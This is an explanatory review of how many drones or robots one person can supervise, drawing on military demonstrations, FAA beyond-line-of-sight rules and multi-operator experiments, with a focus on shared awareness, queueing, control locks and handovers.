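The other OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, reports a higher number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a November 2021 demonstration in which one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user drew commands as gestures, which worked the same way on a laptop, touchscreen or headset. The vehicles could pass messages directly to one another, so they did not all depend on one base station. The figure comes from the developers' own demonstration and is weaker evidence about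 the operator than CCAST's recordings.

Taranta and colleagues are unusually clear about staffing. Over five large exercises, their team settled into five jobs, each about as much as one person could handle without being overloaded:

- The swarm commander sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as the mission goes on, but does not command the vehicles.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into tactics, follows what is happening and reports to the commander.
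- The swarm health engineer watches the network and the state of single vehicles, and repairs faults remotely.
- The field operations officer is responsible for launching, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- The field support crew collects the vehicles and gets them ready to go out again.

The ratio of 174 to 1 includes only the person in the second of these jobs. Including one person in each job would give about 35 vehicles per person, and the actual number was lower because the field support crew had more than one member. A title can't be assumed to mean the same job across teams, since the swarm commander in CCAST did the work that Northrop Grumman's team gave to its swarm operator.

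The health engineer matters most for the span of control, because Northrop Grumman's operator could hand problems with single vehicles to the engineer and concentrate on the group. The engineer still had to do that work, and with a larger or less reliable swarm would reach a limit before the operator did. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures.

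For comparison, two people controlled 50 drones in an earlier US project, which Taranta and colleagues treat as a forerunner of OFFSET.

### Military systems in 2025 and 2026

The groups in use in Ukraine are far smaller. According to The Straits Times, a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025, with one operator and three drones. The operator finds a target through the camera of a scout drone, and the other two act on it automatically. Swarmer, which sells the system, says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but one operator may not have controlled all 25.

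Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, divides the work differently. Software flies the drones to an area and keeps them circling there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator has identified the targets they should attack. A soldier who uses Pasika calls it highly effective, but that is only one person's opinion.

We can't tell from either case how many people the whole operation needs. Even with two fewer pilots, three drones still need people to prepare, launch and repair them.

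China claims it can control 96 drones from one vehicle, the largest number claimed for any of the recent systems. That number is per vehicle, and a vehicle can hold several operators. With four operators, each would control 24 drones. It is also unclear from the claim which decisions the operators would make and which they would leave to the software.

The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system in which drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several aircraft, Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports. These announcements show that companies are flying such systems, but they don't establish how many drones one person can direct.

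### Four drones for one police pilot

Civil aviation authorities have to approve a specific number of drones per pilot, so their decisions are easier to compare. In September 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four drones at once, beyond the pilot's line of sight. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA then introduced a quicker procedure for public safety organisations and approved 12 more police forces and sheriff's offices. These details come from *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones. The approvals are good evidence of what the FAA permits, but the article's claims about the ease of the work are advertising.

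A pilot supervising four drones usually has to pay close attention to only one or two. When a drone runs low on battery, the pilot can send a second one to take its place, and the software flies both there and back. When a new call comes in, the pilot can send another drone to it while the first one flies home and lands by itself. For inspections and patrols, the pilot starts up to four preplanned routes and watches their progress. The drones fly independently of each other, so this is supervisory control of several drones, not control of a swarm.

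The drones are kept in docks, and the pilot can work from anywhere in the country. Nobody has to drive to the site before a flight, so some of the field staff that the OFFSET teams needed are unnecessary.

| System | Vehicles per operator | Other people | What the operator decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAST, 16 November 2021 | 74 real vehicles in 35 minutes | Battery crew, safety spotters, dispatcher, team leader | When to start each part of the plan, and which tactics to add | Workload recordings of operators who helped build the system |
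| Northrop Grumman, November 2021 | 174 | Commander, health engineer, field crew | Which tactics will carry out the commander's plan | Developers' demonstration |
| Swarmer, September 2025 | 3 | People to prepare and launch the drones | What the target is | Press report of use in war |
| Las Vegas police, from September 2025 | Up to 4 | Nobody has to travel to the dock | Which call or site each drone goes to | Official approval, described by the manufacturer |

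### A rule without a number

The United States is about to replace such case-by-case approvals with a general rule for drones that fly out of sight, including delivery fleets. The FAA's proposal, published on 7 August 2025, sets no fixed number of drones per person. It would bar a company from assigning a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Nilsson (2025) in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. Responsibility for safety would move from the individual pilot to the company. Each operation would need an operations supervisor as well as a flight coordinator, according to Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025) in *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*.

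Under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, the proposal would limit how many drones a company can fly at the same time, as DroneLife (2025) explains. The law firm Pillsbury lists the limits as 100 drones for package delivery and 25 for surveying. A delivery firm with 100 drones in the air might employ five coordinators with 20 drones each or ten with 10 each, and it would have to show that its choice was safe. Firms with larger fleets would need the second kind, which involves closer supervision by the FAA.

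The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. The rule has been under government review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior Department of Transportation official said the final version will be very close to the published one.

The requirement to handle "emergency conditions" will probably limit the ratio more than anything else in the proposal. Suppose a coordinator has 20 delivery drones in the air when a storm arrives, and needs 20 seconds to choose a safe landing place for each. The last drone has to wait more than six minutes. On a calm day, the same person might have almost nothing to do. If the drones can find landing places by themselves, the company can justify a much higher ratio, but it then has to prove that the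 software works in a storm.

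## How several operators share one picture

The OFFSET teams needed several people for one swarm, and a search that lasts all night needs more than one shift of operators. If a second operator joins the town search, the two can answer more requests from the drones, but each also has to keep track of what the other is doing. The extra help is wasted if one sends a drone to the school while the other is already looking at pictures of it.

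### What each person needs to know

Researchers who extended Endsley's model from individuals to teams distinguish team awareness from shared awareness. Team awareness is good when each member knows what their own role requires. Shared situational awareness covers only the facts that several members all need and all understand correctly.

A team can work well with little overlap in what its members know. At Fort Campbell, the swarm sent its positions to the safety spotters' phones, which vibrated when a vehicle came too close, according to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*. The spotters didn't need to know the position of a drone on the far side of town. The two operators of the town search need to share far more, including which streets the drones have finished and who is directing which drones.

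Suppose two operators need the same ten facts, and one knows eight of them while the other knows seven. If the two facts the first operator lacks are among the three the second lacks, both know the same seven. If they lack entirely different facts, they have only 8 + 7 − 10 = 5 in common. The average score is 7.5 in both cases, so a researcher who tests the operators separately and averages the results can't distinguish the two teams.

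In 2006, the human-factors researcher Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a different account, distributed situational awareness, in which knowledge is spread across people and displays. Nobody needs to hold all of it as long as each person gets the right part in time. This reverses the ranking of the two teams, because the operators who share five facts know all ten between them, while those who share seven are missing two.

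Whether both operators need the same information depends on whether there is time to ask for it. Both need to know immediately if a drone is about to land in a crowded street, but they can rely on one operator's memory or a written log to find out who checked the school an hour ago.

To measure shared awareness, a researcher can ask both operators the same SAGAT questions and count the answers that both got right. Counting the answers on which they agree would also include any mistakes they share. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, and the first operator gets two wrong while the second gets the same two and one more wrong. They agree on nine answers but are both right on only seven. Researchers who use the distributed account instead trace who passed which information to whom, and look for information that arrived late or not at all. In several experiments with pairs of operators,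 researchers used neither method and asked people how well they understood their partner, which measures confidence as well as knowledge.

### Sectors, roles or a common pool

How much the operators need to share depends on how they divide the swarm.

| Division | In the town search | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sectors | One operator takes the drones north of the river, the other those to the south | Each has fewer drones to watch and gets to know the area | One can be overloaded while the other has nothing to do |
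| Specialised roles | One checks what the cameras find, the other deals with faults | Each gets practice at one kind of problem | The operator with the quieter role may stop paying attention |
| Common pool | Either operator helps any drone | A free operator can always take the next request | Both may act on the same drone, or each may leave it to the other |

If the operators split the work by sector, they mainly need to share what happens near the river. If they split it by role, both deal with the same drones, so one might order drone 31 home because its battery is weak while the other is using its camera to look at an injured person. If they share a pool of drones, they need the most shared knowledge, because either operator may have to take over any drone at any moment.

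### One queue or two

A pool should shorten the time that drones wait for help. Suppose each of the two operators is busy 80% of the time and each request takes 20 seconds. With separate queues, the formula for a single operator gives

wait = 0.8 × 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 80 seconds

If both operators take requests from one queue, the formula becomes

wait = (busy fraction)² × service time / (1 − (busy fraction)²) = 0.64 × 20 / 0.36 = 36 seconds

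The pool cuts the wait by more than half because no drone waits for one operator while the other is free. But an operator in a pool often gets a drone that their partner handled last, and has to work out what it was doing. If this adds 2 seconds to each request, each operator is busy 88% of the time and the wait rises to 76 seconds. The longer wait and the extra 2 seconds together cancel almost all of the gain.

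| Busy time without the extra work | Separate queues | Pool | Pool with 2 s extra per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 s | 7 s | 10 s |
| 80% | 80 s | 36 s | 76 s |
| 90% | 180 s | 85 s | 18 min |

At 50%, the operators could spend about 6 extra seconds on each request before the pool lost its advantage. At 90%, just 2 extra seconds make the pool far worse than separate queues. Pooling is therefore riskiest for the busiest operators.

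These figures depend on the assumptions behind the single-operator queue, such as random arrivals, and on four more:

- The separate queues get equal shares of the requests.
- Both operators are equally fast and can deal with any request.
- The two operators never take the same request.
- The operators spend no time talking to each other.

Real teams depart from these assumptions. Two operators in a pool may lose time by both turning to the same drone. Operators with separate sectors may help each other when one falls behind, which gives them some of the benefit of a pool. In *Modeling teamwork in supervisory control of multiple robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2014) significantly improved their simulation of such teams by including this kind of backup.

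### Two operators and 24 robots

Researchers in Pittsburgh compared assigned and shared robots in a simulated building full of rooms and obstacles, where pairs of operators used 24 ground robots to look for victims. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), the operators had to plan the robots' routes. Pairs in which each operator had 12 robots searched a slightly larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) added robots that planned their own routes. This autonomy improved the results, but the effects of assigning or sharing the robots were "equivocal".

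An average over all the sharing pairs may hide differences in how they shared. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010) looked more closely at 30 pairs who had 25 minutes, equal authority over all the robots and no instructions on how to cooperate. Eleven pairs controlled all 24 robots jointly. Twelve split the robots between them, as if the researchers had assigned each person a share. The other seven followed no consistent strategy.

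The joint pairs found significantly more victims, and marked the victims' positions more accurately, than the pairs who split the robots. However, eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with only three of the 12 that split. Route planning alone raised the average from 12.3 victims to 15.9, so it could explain much of the difference. After accounting for the type of robot, the researchers still found a significant effect of strategy on the number of victims found per square metre. But the pairs chose their own strategies, and people who already worked well together may have been more willing to share.

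Sharing also created confusion. The pairs with shared robots later deleted nearly half of their marks on the map, compared with about 16% for people with their own robots. Some deletions are useful corrections, but a map is a poor guide to where the victims are if nearly half of its marks will be deleted.

*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) used the same simulation with 48 people at MIT, working in pairs. In half the pairs, the two people shared 24 robots that explored by themselves. In the other half, each person had 12 robots and could see the partner's robots on the map but not their video. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, the errors in marking them or the area explored.

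Workload was lower in the pool, mainly because the partners evened it out. The higher of the two partners' workload scores was significantly lower in the pool than in the sector teams, but their average score was not. The partners in a pool also differed more in how many victims each found. Gao and colleagues suggest that the better searcher took on more of the work, which fixed sectors prevent.

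The pool teams talked for an average of 178 seconds per session and the sector teams for 53. In the queue example, an operator who is busy 80% of the time handles 60 requests in 25 minutes. If the extra 125 seconds of talk stopped all other work, it would add about 2 seconds to each request, roughly enough to remove the pool's advantage. The real delay was probably shorter, because people can talk while they watch a video. The talk was also useful, since pool teams that talked more made fewer errors.

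*Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) cites an experiment in which operators performed worse when they shared a pool of robots, because they risked giving the same robots conflicting goals. The burden of coordination probably varies with the task. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines how this burden grows when several operators share several remotely piloted aircraft.

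### Specialists and spare capacity

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010), 48 people at Brigham Young University took part in a simulated bomb-disposal exercise, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The others had the same six robots plus eight that cleared mines outdoors.

With both kinds of robot, pairs cleared an average of 30.5 mines in 20 minutes, barely more than the 28 that people cleared alone. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and once those were gone, the rest were hard to find. The second operator made more difference to workload. Each person in a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure. Each also controlled over 35% fewer robots, so judging only by robots per operator would make the pairs look worse.

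Pairs often divided the work on their own initiative, with one partner looking for mines and the other for bombs. The more unequally two partners divided the mine-clearing robots, the more mines they cleared (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no such relation for bombs. Whetten and colleagues conclude that specialisation is important in mixed teams, but their measure overstates the evidence for this. It is the difference between the numbers of mine-clearing robots that the two partners used. If one partner used six and the other none, the pair would score 6, while a pair with three and none would score 3, even though both are completely specialised. The first pair would probably clear more mines simply because it used more robots.

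The researchers also simulated how operators could use spare time. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction to account for communication. The simulation assumes that a robot does better whenever it gets extra attention. This is reasonable for independent robots, but a swarm that needs time to settle could do worse if two operators used their spare time to keep adjusting it.

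Nagavalli, Chandarana and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Operator Gesture Control of Robotic Swarms Using Wearable Devices*, also found better performance with two operators than with one in controlling a real swarm by gestures. They attribute this to dividing the functions between the operators, but simply having a second person could also explain it.

Operators may work better together without fixed roles. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 28 operators worked in pairs with eight real robots. When both partners had the same role and all the controls, they quickly settled on working in parallel, and this arrangement gave the best results. When the researchers assigned each partner a role and a way of giving commands, the one with less to do was easily distracted. Of the 28 operators, 25 preferred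 equal roles.

This does not contradict the results from Brigham Young, because the specialists there had chosen their roles and could help each other at any time. In the town search, the operators could start with different jobs but keep access to all the drones, so the operator who handles faults could check pictures during a quiet hour.

### Talking and lending robots

Most of these experiments used robots that worked independently. *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023) describes a simulated swarm of 20 robots that two operators shared. Each operator drove a leader robot, and part of the swarm followed it. When the leaders moved apart, some followers left their groups and formed a chain between the leaders to keep them in radio contact. The operators scored points by bringing enough robots to marked areas, each of which needed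 between one and 12.

The 52 participants worked in pairs. In 14 pairs, the partners sat near each other and could talk. In the other 12, they did not know who their partner was and could only send requests for robots through the interface. Each pair did one ten-minute trial in which they could send each other robots and one in which they could not.

The pairs who talked scored 103 points on average, significantly more than the silent pairs' 96. But talking did not significantly change how people rated their own situational awareness. It may have helped in another way, such as by letting partners agree on what to do next. It may also have improved what partners knew in common without affecting the ratings, because a person can feel well informed without knowing what their partner believes.

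Operators' scores did not change significantly when they sent robots to each other. Doing so let them work farther apart and reduced the distance the robots travelled, but some operators lost time waiting for borrowed robots to arrive. The swarm was also small for the size of the tasks, so operators often soon needed the robots they had lent.

In the follow-up paper *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues report that many of the best silent pairs tried to anticipate their partner's needs. One participant judged the size of a task and estimated how many robots to send. The researchers also had two operators share real robots, which completed five tasks in about two and a half minutes. This shows the exchange works on real machines, but one successful run doesn't show how much it helps.

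Speech and messages can complement each other. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) had 28 operators try different displays and ways of communicating, and a mixture worked best in both cases. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), pairs of operators had eight minutes to move six objects with nine robots, using a display that showed information in the centre, at the edges or in both places. The advantage of a mixture suggests that operators in the town search should be able to talk but should not have to announce everything, since a map can show 25 routes faster than a person can read them out.

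### Sharing a table or a network

*A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, in which 18 pairs searched a simulated office and a simulated hospital with three ground robots. Both partners wore mixed-reality headsets, which placed a virtual miniature model of the building in their real surroundings. In one trial, they stood in the same room, saw the model in the same place and could talk. In the other, they were in separate rooms, each with their own copy of the model, and could not talk.

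| | Same room | Separate rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Tags found in ten minutes, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Awareness of partner's actions, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Understanding of partner's intentions | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Ease of handing over control | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Clarity about who controls a robot | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Only the differences in the second, third and fourth rows are significant. People therefore felt better coordinated in the same room without finding more tags. With 18 pairs and widely varying scores, the experiment could have missed a difference of one tag. Practice mattered more than the room, since pairs found 3.3 tags on average in their first trial and 4.9 in their second.

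Adekoya and colleagues attribute the better ratings to the shared model, but the pairs who had it could also talk to and see each other. Two people with separate models and a voice link might have given the same ratings. With three robots, operators could also easily see what their partners were doing. An operator with 50 drones on the map would have more trouble spotting which ones had just received new orders.

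### What the common map has to show

To avoid duplicating work, operators who share a map need to see each robot's position, who is controlling it, and where it is going. Adekoya and colleagues' display shows free robots in white, robots the viewer is controlling in green, and robots someone else is controlling in red. It can also draw each robot's goal and planned route.

A route shows where a drone is going but not why. One operator may be keeping drone 12 near the market until the smoke clears, while another thinks it is idle and sends it away. A short note on the map, such as "waiting for smoke to clear", would prevent this and help the first operator remember the plan after an interruption.

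Operators need to agree on what words and colours mean. If a street turns grey when a drone has flown along it, one operator may take grey to mean "flown over" and the other "checked for injured people". Customising the display helps an operator who works alone, but it can cause similar confusion in a pair. If one operator mentions "the three drones by the bridge", a partner who has hidden drones with low batteries may see only two.

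Each alert also needs to be assigned to one operator. If every alert goes to both, the first operator has just as many to deal with as before, and each may assume the other is handling it. The system could send the alert to the operator who is directing the drone, show the other that it has done so, and pass it on if nobody responds within, say, 30 seconds.

Software that alerts operators to a problem with how they are working should let them decide what to do about it. In some sessions of the MIT experiment, the software warned operators who spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. In others, it also switched them to a different robot five seconds later. After a victim came into view, sector teams took an average of 88 seconds to mark the victim with only the warning, 103 seconds with no help and 129 seconds with the forced switch. Gao and colleagues suspect that the forced switch interrupted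 operators, who then needed time to regain awareness of the situation.

### When two people command the same robot

If both operators send drone 12 to different places, the system needs a rule for which order to follow. In the Brigham Young simulation, a robot followed the last command it received. This rule is simple and never leaves a robot locked, but the first operator may still think the drone is flying north after the second has sent it to the market.

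Adekoya and colleagues prevent this by letting only one operator at a time hold a lease, or lock, on a robot. An operator gets the lease by opening the robot's control panel, giving it a task or steering it, and the controls for commanding it then become unavailable to everyone else. Once the holder has closed the panel and is no longer steering the robot or giving it a task, another operator can take the lease. Otherwise, someone who took a break could leave a robot locked for an hour. All operators have equal priority, so the first to claim a robot keeps it while they are using it. The leases prevented conflicting control of the same robot throughout the experiment.

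Even when individual robots are locked, the operators could still send two drones to search the same street or send drones across each other's paths. Group commands make locking harder. Suppose one operator orders all 50 drones home because of a storm while the other holds the leases on three of them. If the system rejects the whole order, the 47 drones it could have recalled stay in the storm too. If it carries out the order for those 47, it should immediately tell both operators which three are staying and who holds them.

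An emergency stop should override every lease, since the person who sees the danger may not be the one controlling the drones. The operator who was in control then needs to see who stopped the drones and why, or may restart them.

Locks are also difficult to apply to robots that follow local rules. One operator may have locked ten drones, but if those drones match the speed and direction of their neighbours, another operator can change their course by turning the drones next to them. To prevent this, designers could lock whole groups and make the robots ignore neighbours from other groups, except to avoid collisions.

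### Handing over drones

Operators hand over drones when a shift ends, when a drone enters another sector or when an operator has too much to do. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* reports how 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and other experts would manage these handovers for large cargo aircraft without pilots on board. The experts discussed 25 scenarios for NASA in May 2022.

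They wanted the receiving pilot to know the area and have time to spare. Software could list suitable pilots by current workload, and a pilot should be able to review the flight before accepting it. For planned handovers, they preferred quiet moments near the border between two sectors, before the aircraft had to make radio contact with the next controller.

An overloaded pilot would usually keep the aircraft with a problem and hand over those flying normally, because the problem would take longest to explain. The experts made an exception for busy airspace. A pilot with one aircraft approaching a large airport and another in trouble on a quiet route might do better to hand over the one in trouble.

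The software would fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, instructions from air traffic control, faults and nearby traffic, and the incoming pilot would verify it. Pilots could also keep running notes on important events. Some experts suggested that the incoming pilot should watch before taking control and the outgoing pilot should stay for a while afterwards. Others objected that this would reduce the number of aircraft each pilot could handle. The group did not agree on when legal responsibility should pass to the incoming pilot.

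The study did not test these proposals, which came from experienced people. They also concern a few aircraft at a time, while small drones are flown in larger numbers. If a briefing takes 15 seconds per drone, handing over 25 drones takes more than six minutes. Handing them over as five groups would take 75 seconds, plus the time to mention any drone whose condition differs from the rest of its group.

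For a swarm, the checklist should also include the last group command and when it was given. Without this, a new operator who sees the drones drifting may think they have no orders and send a new command while they are still settling into the formation the previous operator requested. The handover should end with the new operator repeating who now controls which groups. Otherwise, each operator could believe the other is controlling a particular group.

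### Seeing the same thing and being wrong

Two operators can look at the same map and understand it differently. Suppose both see that drone 31 has stopped over the street by the school. The first thinks the second is holding it there to watch an injured person, while the second thinks it is waiting for the first to send it home. If a researcher asked only where the drone was, both would answer correctly. To find the difference, the researcher would have to ask why it stopped and what will happen next.

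A common display can also spread one mistake to everyone. If a drone fails but the software still marks its street as searched, both operators will send the other drones elsewhere. When one asks whether the street is finished, the other looks at the same map and says yes. Both then feel more certain, though neither has checked whether the street was searched.

Sharing a display weakens one of the main arguments for a second observer. Suppose each operator overlooks 20% of the injured people in the pictures, and their mistakes are independent. Then both overlook only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. But if the software shows neither operator the pictures of 10% of the injured people, they miss all of those and 4% of the rest, or 13.6% in total. A third operator would reduce this to about 10.7%, and no number of operators looking at the same display could bring it below 10%.

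The operators therefore need a way to check the display against another source. One of them could open the drone's own search log or send a second drone to take new pictures. The map could also show when each street's status last changed and whether a person or the software changed it. An operator could then see that a street is marked "searched" because of a single report from a drone that has since stopped reporting.
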